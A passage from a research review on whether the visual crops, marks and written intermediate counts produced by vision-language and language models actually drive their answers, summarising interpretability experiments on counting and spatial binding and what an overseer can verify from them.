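The text was about as useful as the image. Gemini scored 0.4 points lower with the text, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher. The two helped with somewhat different questions, since Gemini got 10.7% right only with the image and 10.3% right only with the text.

This result is encouraging for an overseer who has the text but not the image. But the text came from solutions to questions about that image, and the first passage may already describe what the question asks about, such as the colour of a helmet. The researchers found the final answer in only 5 of the 1,000 sets of crop commands, but that check did not cover the reasoning passage. The experiment also measures what a second model can recover from the text, which may differ from what the original model used to reach its answer.

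Shao and colleagues argue that such systems rely mostly on the text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 65,000 solutions, once with the crops and once with a fixed line of text in place of each crop. The model averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks without crops and 69.8% with them, so the crops were unnecessary for that level of accuracy. But the original Qwen model averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks by answering directly, so the comparison does not show that either kind of tool call is better than none.

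A smaller experiment also makes the result harder to interpret. A model trained on the complete text averaged 73.1% on three benchmarks. Removing only the crop commands from the training text lowered this to 66.3%, and removing only the reasoning lowered it to 61.8%. Removing both, which left just the empty structure of a tool call, gave 71.6%. Shao and colleagues think this last model fell back on answering directly. If so, good accuracy with the complete text does not prove that the model needed the text.

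The coordinates are the part of a tool call that a reader can most easily compare with the image. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on examples with either the correct coordinates or coordinates shuffled between examples. The models averaged 78.3% with correct coordinates and 78.6% with shuffled ones. Training on shuffled coordinates did not detectably lower the score, so an overseer can't take a high score as evidence that a model's coordinates are right. Changing the coordinates a model writes while answering would test more directly whether it relies on them, but the experiment did not do this.

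### Does the answer depend on the cited region?

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) changed the evidence in the middle of a solution. They tested two models that reason with image crops, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one test, they replaced each crop with a part of the image that barely overlapped it, left the written reasoning unchanged, and compared the final answers. In a second test, they kept the crops and planted mistakes in the text.

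On V-Star, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, the wrong crops lowered DeepEyes' accuracy by 1.05 points and Pixel-Reasoner's by 1.64. Neither drop was statistically significant. Mistakes in the text lowered their accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

The experiment shows that the crop had little influence on the answer beyond what had already reached the text. The models may still have used their crops, because they wrote the later text after seeing the original crop and may have recorded what it showed. A sentence such as "the helmet is white" would still point to the right answer after the crop changed.

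The crops often did not support the text, which makes them less useful to a reader. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated DeepEyes' crops as supporting its answer in 50% of V-Star cases and Pixel-Reasoner's in 26%. Liu and colleagues trained a model with an extra reward for small crops that contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o rated this model's crops as supporting its answer in 61% of cases, and swapping them lowered accuracy by 3.66 points (p = 0.016). On a second benchmark, HR-Bench 4K, the swap lowered accuracy by only 0.63 points. Better crops did not consistently go with higher accuracy.

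Regions seem to matter more when a model receives them before it starts to reason. In *Perceive-to-Reason*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B correct boxes and crops with each V-Star question, and its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 90.6%. Unlike a neutral scaffold, these boxes showed the model which part of the image to look at. When the model first had to draw the boxes itself, it still reached 89.0%. A reader can check such a box against the question, although the model also has the whole image and may use evidence from outside the box.

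Another way to test dependence is to remove an object from the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this for about 5,300 image and question pairs with an AI image editor. The researchers measured how far the edit moved the probabilities that eight open models gave to the possible answers:

shift = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in probability

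If removing an object moves a model from 70% "yes" and 30% "no" to 50% each, the shift is 0.2. Reasoning that reflects the evidence should mention an object more often when removing it causes a larger shift. When models reasoned before answering, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged only 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it was 0.303 and 0.264.

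Some of that difference may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 images without removing anything, and tested one model on them. When the model reasoned first, redrawing alone caused an average shift of 0.079, more than half of the 0.138 caused by removing an object. When it answered first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. The extra noise could make the reasoning look less faithful than explanations even if it isn't. The photographs had no printed marks, so the low correlations apply to ordinary mentions of objects and might be higher for numbered ones.

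A description can match the image without affecting the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) counts a step as faithful if it describes the image accurately, which a reader can check by looking. Training can make descriptions more accurate while making the answer depend less on the evidence. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), training on written rationales raised the rationales' score for fitting the image from 61.5% to 79.3%, but the answers' sensitivity to edits of the evidence the rationales relied on fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

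In the closest test of numbered marks, Jia and colleagues secretly deleted a tag that a model had placed while counting. They also found that the model's answer matched its number of tags in 95% of runs for Qwen3-VL-8B, 65% for GPT-5 mini and 37% for Grok 4.5. The models could not delete a tag they had placed by mistake, so a mismatch was not always a bad sign. When the two differed, the answer was usually closer to the true count.

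Jia and colleagues also considered whether a model might settle on a total first and then place that many tags. Models don't usually seem to do this, since on crowded photographs the number of tags matched the model's unaided answer in only 10% to 53% of images, depending on the model. In a smaller comparison, plain dots gave about the same accuracy as numbered tags, but the answer matched the number of marks less often.

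ReGap-Bench varied whether the shapes had numbers, but not which number each shape had. Printing 7 on two triangles would be a more direct test. A model that counts distinct labels should then give a total one too low, while a model that gets its total some other way should not. If the model instead writes that two shapes share a number, that would at least show it had matched the labels to the shapes.

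## What changes inside a language model when a list is divided into parts?

Unlike a number printed on an image, a separator in a text is a token of its own, so researchers can follow what happens at that token and after it, layer by layer. Hasani and colleagues did this for a simple task, counting the items in a list that repeats one word. For example, take a list that repeats "apple" 19 times, with vertical bars dividing it into parts of 7, 4 and 8. Around the second part, it looks like this:

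> … apple, apple | apple, apple, apple, apple | apple, apple …

The prompt tells the model to count each part, report the counts and add them up. A correct response would be "part1: 7, part2: 4, part3: 8, Final answer: 19".

### Bars and written counts

This scaffold combines the bars with a request to write down each part's count. Hasani and colleagues tested the bars and the request separately and together. The table shows the percentage of totals that were exactly right. Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-27B are open-weight models, and the other two are larger commercial ones.

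| Model | Items in the list | Plain list, total only | Plain list, "step by step" | Bars, total only | Bars and written counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Llama3-8B | 31–40 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31–40 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Gemma3-27B | 31–40 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
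| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither the bars nor the written counts helped much alone, and bars alone usually lowered scores. Using both did best in every row, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. On lists of 11 to 20 items, Llama3-8B scored 76 points higher with both than with bars alone, but only 4 points higher than on the plain list. Its gain over the plain list was larger on longer lists, which it could hardly count without help, but even with both it got most of those totals wrong.

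The instructions for written steps also differed. For lists with bars, the instruction was to count each part in a fixed format, while for plain lists it was only "Let's count step by step". Some of the advantage of combining bars with written steps could therefore come from the more specific instruction.

### The running count

Explaining these results requires knowing how a model counts a list without writing anything down. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied this with lists of up to nine items in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Existing tools for translating activations into words gave noisy results for numbers, so the researchers built CountScope, which uses activation patching. They copy the activations at one word in a list into a placeholder word in an almost empty counting prompt, then see what number the model answers. If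 the activations from the third apple make the model answer "3", they carry a count of three.

In Qwen2.5-7B, CountScope recovered the right position with a probability of at least 0.94 for each of the first seven repeated words, and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. In the example, the seventh "apple" would encode the number 7.

Those activations might just record each word's place in the list. To find out whether the model updates a count from one item to the next, the researchers copied the last few items of one list over the first few items of another. A model that continued from the copied count would give this total:

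total = items in first list + items in second list − items copied

Suppose researchers copy the last two of five apples over the first two of six. The second list still has six apples, but a counter that continued from the first list would reach 5 + 6 − 2 = 9. When two items were copied and the question came before the list, Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted total an average probability of 0.82. That probability was close to zero when only one item was copied, and 0.10 when two were copied but the question came after the list. The evidence for a running counter is therefore strong mainly when the instruction to count comes before the list, as it does in the experiments with bars.

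The counter also seems to need more layers to reach higher counts. Counts from one to nine became readable in successively later layers of Qwen2.5-7B, from about layer 5 to layer 16 of 28. The researchers conclude that a model has too few layers to count a long list. Their layer measurements stop at nine items, so applying this explanation to failures at 30 or 40 items is an extrapolation. Qwen2.5-7B does, however, become less confident beyond ten items. It also tends towards familiar numbers, often answering 15 for a list of 16 and 20 for a list of 21 or 22.

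### How the count restarts at each bar

When Hasani and colleagues applied CountScope to lists with bars, they found that the count restarted after each bar. The last apple in the second part of the example would carry a count of 4 instead of 11. The count in each part then stays within the range the model can handle reliably, however long the whole list is.

The last comma in a part also carries that part's count, and in later parts it does so more reliably than the last word. The 2025 experiments had found that a comma carries a count one higher than the number of items before it, so the last comma in a four-item list carries a 4 even though it comes before the fourth item.

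A run of different items can also restart the model's count, as a bar does. Hasani and colleagues found that in a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple was 4, not 6. When only one different item interrupted the apples, the count continued. A single bar does restart the count, so it probably does more than interrupt a run of identical words. The prompt's explanation that bars separate groups may also matter.

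### From the list to the written total

The model still has to carry each count from the list to its answer. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the number after "part2:", its attention went mostly to the last word and last comma of the second part. The tokens just before the total attended strongly to the part counts already written and only weakly to the original list. Both patterns were clearest in layers 19 to 23.

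Attention alone can't show that the model uses this route, so Hasani and colleagues let the model process the whole list, then set the activations at a part's last comma and last word to zero in every layer. The probability of the correct count for that part fell sharply. In the 2025 experiments, zeroing the last item of an undivided list lowered the probability of the correct total by 0.95 on average, more than zeroing any other item did. If the model had counted the items only when it answered, zeroing any one of them should have had about the same effect.

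To find the components that move the count, the researchers zeroed the same two tokens at one layer at a time. They also zeroed them at every layer and restored a single layer. Layer 22 had the most influence. They then blocked attention heads one by one. Head 13 in that layer mattered most for writing the part counts, and head 1 for writing the total, so copying a count and adding up counts rely on partly different components.

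Many heads that attended strongly to the right tokens made little difference when blocked. Hasani and colleagues suggest that other heads compensated. Another possibility is that the blocked heads had little influence in the first place.

In the most informative test, researchers swapped activations between two responses. In one, the model had counted parts of 7, 4 and 8, for a total of 19. In the other, it had counted 5, 6 and 3, for a total of 14. The researchers swapped the activations at the second step, in layers 18 to 24, and let the model finish both responses. The totals became 21 and 12, as they would if the 4 and the 6 had been swapped.

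This is good evidence that the model added up the part counts it had written rather than counting the list again. An overseer can then treat those counts as part of how the model reached its answer, not just a plausible explanation of it. But the swap also produced a response that listed 7, 4 and 8 and gave a total of 21. The model was adding a number held in its activations, which the researchers had made different from the written digit. In an ordinary run the two should usually agree, because the written digit is part of the model's input. An overseer without access to activations could test this by changing the written 4 to a 6 and checking whether the total rises by two.

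### Why bars fail without written counts

Hasani and colleagues found that the bars restart the model's count even when the prompt asks for only the total. In the example, the activations would then hold a 7, a 4 and an 8, but no 19, and the model would have no written counts of the parts to add up.

The model may instead output the largest count it finds. The 2025 experiments support this for undivided lists. When Hasani and colleagues replaced a list's final item with one from a longer list, the answer tended to become the longer list's count. When the replacement came from a shorter list, the answer tended to be one less than the original count, which was the largest count still present. Outputting the largest count would give 8 for the list of 19 apples.

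Llama3-8B's errors fit this explanation fairly well. On lists of 11 to 30 items divided by bars, 43.6% of its wrong totals equaled the size of the largest part. On the shorter of those lists, its wrong totals were off by about seven on average. Each part held six to nine items, so a model that reported the size of only one part of a two-part list would be off by about that much. Only 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong totals equaled the size of the largest part, and its typical error was smaller, so something else must account for most of its failures.

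Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. On lists of 91 to 100 items, bars alone raised its accuracy from 20% to 79%. The prompt told it to count each part and add the counts, so it may have done this in hidden reasoning before giving its total, but Hasani and colleagues do not say whether hidden reasoning was on.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, also did well with bars alone, getting 75% of lists of 41 to 50 items right, compared with 4% on plain lists. Hasani and colleagues suggest that its mathematical training helps it combine the part counts internally. If Gemini does the same, there may be no written part counts to check. If Gemini instead uses hidden reasoning, the counts exist but the overseer can't see them.

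Asking Qwen2.5-Math-7B for written counts, which a reader could check, lowered its accuracy on those same lists from 75% to 52%.

### Errors a reader can find

For most models, written part counts also help a reader locate an error, which a total alone does not. If a model answers the example with 7, 5 and 8, and a total of 20, a reader can check the addition without looking at the list, then find the mistake by counting the words in the second part, which has four.

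Hasani and colleagues separated counting errors from adding errors in the responses where the model wrote out its counts. The last column shows how often the total equaled the sum of those counts, whether or not the counts were right.

| Model | Total correct (%) | Part counts correct (%) | Addition correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 53 | 86 |
| Llama3-8B | 49 | 48 | 96 |
| Gemma3-27B | 71 | 76 | 93 |
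| GPT-4o | 89 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 94 | 97 |

Most failures came from errors in the part counts, which a reader can check against a short stretch of the list. Each part had six to nine words for the open-weight models and 15 to 25 items for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose counts would therefore take longer to check. Llama3-8B got the total right slightly more often than it got all the part counts right, which suggests that a few of its counting errors cancelled out. A reader who checked only the total would miss those errors.

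Dividing a list into parts saves work when a reader can check a sample of the parts, share them among several people, or compare two responses and recount only the parts where they differ. A reader who checks every part still has to count the whole list.

### Commas as a shortcut

A model that writes a count of four apples may have counted the punctuation instead of the apples. In 2025, Hasani and colleagues found that commas often carried the running count more clearly than the words did. In lists of different fruits, CountScope recovered the right number with a probability of 0.12 from the ninth fruit and 0.90 from the eighth comma.

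To test whether the model relied on the commas, researchers copied the first comma's activations over all the later ones and left the words unchanged. The probability of the correct count fell by an average of 0.75 for repeated words and 0.97 for mixed lists. For repeated words, the drop was 0.26 in lists of three but at least 0.97 in lists of six or more.

They also changed the actual punctuation in lists of one to nine repeated words. These are the percentages of correct counts when the question followed the list:

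| Commas | Qwen2.5 | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|
| All in place | 92 | 94 |
| Some replaced with other separators | 8 | 17 |
| Some deleted | 56 | 8 |
| Some repeated | 8 | 56 |
| None | 97 | 19 |

Qwen2.5 did slightly better with no commas than with a full set, but it almost always failed when some commas were replaced with other symbols. Llama3 needed the commas. This difference between the models matches the results of the experiment that copied items from one list to another. When three items were copied, the words influenced Qwen2.5's total more than the commas did, while the commas had more influence on Llama3's.

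Counting commas and counting words give the same answer on a cleanly punctuated list, and the written reasoning looks the same either way. If the list has a doubled comma, the two methods can give different answers. A reader who counts the words would catch the resulting error but could not tell from the response what caused it.

The marks between parts seem to be more flexible. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Hasani and colleagues replaced the bars with labels such as "part1:" or, in another version, put slashes between parts and spaces between words. With written counts, accuracy on lists of 11 to 20 items was 100% with the labels and 74% with the slashes and spaces, compared with 95% with the bars and commas. All three formats did far better than plain lists, but the best and worst of them differed by 26 points.

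A separator can also help for reasons unrelated to restarting a count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models to count the word "apple" repeated ten times with only spaces in between. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. With commas, new lines or bars between the words, it correctly answered 10, even though the list was still not divided into parts and the model wrote no steps.

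Venkatesh traced the error to MLPs in the later layers. With spaces, the MLP in layer 26 pushed the output towards 14, but with any of the three separators it pushed the output towards 10. Replacing that MLP's output with its average from other prompts changed the answer from 14 to 11, so the MLP was only part of the cause. In Llama-3.2-1B, no separator helped. Changing the question to "How many times does the word 'apple' appear" also fixed the larger model's answer, even with spaces.

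Venkatesh argues that the models had the right count all along, because a linear probe could recover it almost perfectly from most layers. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the probe's 13 prompts differed only in how many times the word appeared, so the probe could have predicted the count from any activation that tracked prompt length.

### Counting records in a long passage

Unlike the items in a list of apples, the things to count in most documents are scattered among other text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens taken from essays. A typical record reads "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." They compared 12 pairs of models, or of modes of the same model, in which one used a chain of thought and the other did not. Reasoning before answering raised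 average accuracy by 28 to 63 points. Without it, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for three records to zero for 20.

When the model answered without a chain of thought, the attention heads that gather the records spread their attention over many records at once. When it wrote a chain of thought, it listed the records one by one, and the relevant heads attended mainly to the next record each time. Dividing the list has a similar effect because it also lets the model handle a small part of the task at each step, although in a chain of thought the model does the dividing itself.

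Shan and colleagues then tested where the final count came from. They kept the finished chain of thought fixed and zeroed the activations either at the records in the passage or throughout the chain of thought. The first four columns of results below show the percentage of correct counts for two small open-weight models, both when they reasoned freely and when they were prompted to list every record as a bullet point.

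| Activations zeroed | Qwen3-8B, free reasoning | Gemma-4-E4B, free reasoning | Qwen3-8B, bullet list | Gemma-4-E4B, bullet list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 70 | 100 | 79 |
| Records in the passage | 97 | 70 | 91 | 62 |
| Written reasoning or list | 1 | 15 | 12 | 30 |

Once the reasoning existed, the models' answers depended almost entirely on it. This agrees with the result of swapping part counts in Qwen2.5-7B, but comes from newer models and a less artificial task. The passage affected the answers somewhat more with the bullet lists, so an orderly format did not make the answers depend more on the reasoning.

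The models also used their activations, which a reader can't see, to keep track of their place in the list. Shan and colleagues took reasoning without numbered items and copied the activations from one record into the one before it. Qwen3-8B then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied a record's own activations back into it as a control, Qwen skipped a record in no trials and Gemma in two.

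Skipped records are a particular problem for an overseer. If a model misses each record with probability γ, and the misses are independent, its chance of listing all N is:

(1 − γ)^N

If a model had a 2% chance of missing each record, it would list all 20 only about 67% of the time. A reader could find the missing records only by searching the whole passage, as with shapes left out of a numbered list. In the list with bars, an omission shows up as a wrong count for one short part.

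### Other lists and other models

Hasani and colleagues traced the route from list to total in detail only in Qwen2.5-7B, using lists of repeated fruits and animals. When they mapped attention from the written counts back to the list in Llama and Gemma3-4B, they found the same pattern, but in layers 13 to 18 and 21 to 23, so Qwen's layer numbers do not apply to those models. The running count may be more general. In 2025, Hasani and colleagues repeated the CountScope test on short reports that used a target word five times, and the activations gave the right position an average probability of 0.81. These reports still followed a regular template ("Repeat: apple. Confirm: apple."), so they were only slightly closer to ordinary prose than the lists were.

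Models also seem to fail at counting for different reasons. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes the errors to a poor match between the internal count and the output digits. Retraining only the weights that score those digits raised accuracy to between 61% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to answer with a digit, but had no effect when the model generated text freely.

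In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven larger models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. When a list had an odd number of items, three Qwen-based models and Gemma 2 27B often answered with a nearby even number. Llama tended to undercount, and OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. Every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. A limit on how much text a model can take in would not readily explain this result.

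In that study, models could also count well without dividing the list. When told to list every item before answering, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B counted 97% to 100% of lists of 10 to 15 items correctly. Hasani and colleagues had concluded that written steps help little without bars, but their prompt for plain lists had not specified which steps to write. A precise instruction may be enough for short lists of different words. Long lists of one repeated word are harder, because copying out "apple" 50 times produces a list that is just as hard to count.

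Even models that make the same mistake may need different repairs. In three models that tended to turn odd counts into even ones, Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP. This corrected 20% to 25% of such errors in two Qwen models, but under 6% in Gemma 27B. An overseer who relied on activations would therefore have to trace the count again in each new model, while one who read "part2: 4" in the output could compare it with the list in the same way for any model.

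## What can be seen inside models that reason about images?

Marks on an image are harder to trace than separators in a list, because they pass through the vision encoder first. Most research on the inner workings of vision-language models has used unmarked images, and it has found several mechanisms that a mark could act on. One set of experiments has compared a model's activations with and without marks.

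### How a model points to an object

Suppose a model is shown an orange triangle beside a purple one and has to complete the sentence "There is an orange triangle and a". It has to identify the object already described, select the other one and look up its features. Assouel and colleagues found a group of attention heads for each step. These heads rely on a position index, a pattern of activations that represents a location in the scene, whatever object is there.

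In Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model with 28 layers, heads in layers 12 to 16 match the words "orange triangle" to the image and retrieve that object's index. Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the index of the object that the sentence hasn't described yet. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use that index to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

The researchers found these heads by activation patching. To find the first group, they made a second image in which the two triangles had traded places. They then copied one head's output at the words "orange triangle" from the second run into the first. If the head carries a position, the model now has the wrong place for the orange triangle. It should treat the purple triangle as already described and answer "orange". Each head's score is how far the patch moved the model towards that mistake:

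score = gap after patching − gap before patching

A logit is the number a model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The gap is the logit of the predicted mistake minus the logit of the original answer. A head that carried only colour would score about zero, because the colours are the same in both images. The same three stages appeared in seven models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

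Assouel and colleagues checked that the indices don't depend on content by using realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. They averaged the heads' outputs to estimate an index for "left" and one for "right", then subtracted one and added the other while the model described a scene. At the best settings, this made the model name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, for every group of heads and every model.

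In the Qwen models, the index mostly encodes an object's position relative to the other objects rather than its position in the frame. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models, another open-weight family. A line drawn across a scene might therefore change the indices by changing which objects the model treats as a group, but Assouel and colleagues did not test this.

### Binding errors and position indices

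The indices were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, which is also when models make the most binding errors. To test whether weak indices cause the errors, the researchers recorded the outputs of the selection heads on scenes where every object looked different. They averaged these outputs for each position and used the averages to replace the same heads' outputs on scenes with shared features. The table shows how often each model described the missing object correctly.

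| Model | Distinct objects (%) | Shared features (%) | Shared features, indices replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 |

The replacement closed half of the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, about 30% for two of the others and 11% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Weak indices therefore cause some binding errors. But the replacement also supplied the position to look at, which the model would normally have to compute, and most of the gap remained in three of the four models. Either the replacement was imperfect or many of the errors arise at another step, such as fetching the features.

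The same heads may matter for counting. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to list the objects in a scene and then give the total. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers disabled the 250 highest-scoring of its 2,560 heads, but stayed near 70% when they disabled the 500 lowest-scoring. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lowest-scoring heads may do little for any task. A better control would disable heads that are just as important for a task unrelated to binding.

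### Where the position information comes from

Assouel and colleagues showed that models use position indices, but did not show which part of the model produces them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using images of three objects in a row or column. The model had to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the middle one.

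They first patched the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. In one example, the original image had a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the correct answer was "red". A second image had different colours, and its question asked about the right-hand square, which was black. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the result depended on the layer:

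| Layers patched | Answer | What the activations carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The position "third", which the model then looked up in the original image |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour from the second image |

The answer "blue" is informative because it was wrong for both questions. The model could only produce it by combining a position from one run with a colour from the other. The model therefore determines a position before a colour, as Assouel and colleagues had also found.

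Cui and colleagues then looked for position information in the vision encoder's output, before the language model had processed it. They trained linear probes on the tokens covering the objects to predict whether each object came first, second or third. The probes were almost perfect on new images. When the researchers applied them to the empty background, the predictions formed strips lined up with the objects. For example, the probes also predicted "first" for the background above and below the left-hand square.

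The researchers tested whether the model uses the information in these strips by swapping position information between the left and right of an image while keeping the colours in place. Swapping it only in the tokens covering the squares did not reliably change the answer. When they also swapped it in the background strips, the model switched to the square on the opposite side. The combined swap had this effect on the vision encoder's output and in the language model up to about layer 24.

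They removed the encoder's position information to see what the language model could do alone. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the centre of an image, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Swapping only the squares' tokens now flipped the answer in layers 11 to 20. So the language model can build position information in the objects' tokens, but it seems to rely mainly on the vision encoder's.

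This seems partly at odds with an earlier experiment on the same model, in which Assouel and colleagues redirected 93% to 99% of answers by editing only the objects' tokens. They edited the objects' keys, the vectors that a head compares with its query to determine where it attends, in the late layers that fetch features. They also asked for the colour of a named shape, not of a neighbour. Perhaps the background helps the model identify the relevant location, while the objects' keys determine what it finds there.

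A mark could affect either process, and it changes the image before the vision encoder runs. An overseer who inspected only the activations on the objects could miss much of the effect.

### Strengthening the position signal

If weak position information causes errors in ordinary photographs, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, where the model had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They added the directions found by their position probes to every image token:

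new token = original token + strength × position direction

They did this for all the directions at once, so they didn't need to know where the objects were or which relation the question was about.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 53% | 60% |
| Wrong answers corrected by position directions | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected by random directions | 9.6% | 13.1% |

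The researchers chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates these figures. Each question had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrected it, and trying several strengths gave more chances for a change. Random directions had the same advantage but corrected far fewer answers, so the position directions do matter. The corrections also persisted when the researchers chose the strength on one set of questions and tested it on others.

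The reported accuracies with position directions, 72% and 82%, equal the original score plus the corrected answers, without subtracting any correct answers that the change may have made wrong. On seven benchmarks that did not test spatial relations, the change lowered scores by at most five points.

The direction seems to represent order in general. A probe trained on horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of errors about vertical ones, compared with 35% for a probe trained on vertical arrangements.

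This experiment used no marks, but it shows that a stronger internal signal can raise accuracy without adding text for a reader to check.

### From dots to a number

Counting requires a model to combine information from many places into one number. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which counted one to ten black dots correctly 76% of the time. They made pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and copied activations from the model's run on one image into its run on the other to see whether the answer changed.

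Before layer 15, the count depended on the image tokens. From layer 15, the influence shifted to the last token of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. Copying the activations of the user's instruction had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to move the count, mostly in layers 15 to 22, from the image tokens to the last prompt token, where it produces its answer.

Of the model's 784 attention heads, 43 had a clear effect on the answer. To see what individual heads contributed, the researchers converted each head's output into the words it made most likely. One head in layer 19 attended to the dots and produced the Chinese character for "three". Another, in layer 26, produced a similar result but attended little to the image, so it was probably using a count that earlier heads had extracted.

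When an image had many dots, a head in layer 23 produced digits mixed with Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible." That might help an overseer spot unreliable counts, but a list of likely words is only suggestive. Someone would have to check whether the signal predicts errors on new images.

The prompt asked for only a number, so these results describe counting without written steps. A model that writes "shape 3, shape 7, shape 10" before its total may get the total from that list, as Qwen2.5-7B got its total from the written counts for each part of a divided list. Such a model might still use Che and colleagues' circuit to find each shape, or it might not use the circuit at all.

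### Looking things up by place or by content

A printed label may also change how a model looks something up. Suppose a text mentions a red circle and a green triangle, then assigns the circle to item A and the triangle to item B. To find which item is red, a model could use the position of "red", which came first. It could instead match "red" to "circle", then "circle" to "item A". *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) calls the first strategy positional and the second symbolic.

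Assouel and colleagues also call their position indices "symbolic", but they mean that an index works like a variable, whatever object it stands for. Buzeta and colleagues use the word to mean that the model looks something up by its content.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model on text descriptions with up to eight objects. Its accuracy was perfect on new descriptions of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. They then trained it on images of the same kinds of objects, and after that on a mixture of images and text. Its accuracy on the longer descriptions rose to 69.5%, although no training example had more than eight objects.

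Activation patching suggested why. The researchers built pairs of inputs for which the two strategies would give different answers, then copied activations from one input to the other. In its final layer, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position, but after image training it relied mainly on content. An object can appear anywhere in an image, so its place in the token sequence is no longer a reliable cue.

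Image training also exposed the model to longer inputs, because each image takes up many tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers added meaningless filler tokens to the text. The filler alone raised the text-trained model's accuracy to 57.5%, so longer inputs could explain up to 20 of the 32 points gained. With filler in both conditions, the image-trained model still did better, at 83.6%.

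The same pattern appeared in released models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built from. Other differences in training may have contributed to that gap. In the small models, the strategy also varied with the vision encoder and the random starting weights.

Without retraining a model, an input scaffold might make one strategy easier to use. Ten triangles of the same colour are hard to tell apart by content, so a model would have to rely on position. Numbering the triangles might let it rely on content instead, because "7" and "8" are easy to tell apart.

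### Symbols beside the rows

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, studied marks directly. They used three lines to divide images into four rows, printed one of the symbols &, #, $ and @ beside each row, and told the model to describe the scene row by row using the symbols. For comparison, they gave it the unmarked image and simply asked it to list the objects.

With the marks and the new prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention was more concentrated within the matching row as it described each object. Its activations for an object in the image were also more similar to those for the words describing it, especially in the last few layers. The model worked roughly from top to bottom even on plain images, but this pattern was sharper with the marks. The measurements covered only objects the model described correctly. They also can't isolate the effect of the marks, because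 the prompt changed along with the image.

Hasani and colleagues did separate the two in a test of accuracy. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a model lists most of the objects present and few that are absent.

| Objects in the image | Plain | New prompt only | Marks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

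With 20 objects, the marks and the prompt each helped by about the same amount, and using both helped slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. With 10 objects, the marks alone did not help.

The strongest evidence about the mechanism comes from swapping activations between marked images. Each row of an image had one object and one symbol, with the symbols in random order. For example, a green square might be beside @ in the first image. The researchers copied the square's activations, but not the symbol's, into the & row of the second image, and moved another object's activations the opposite way. They then asked the model what was in row @ of the second image.

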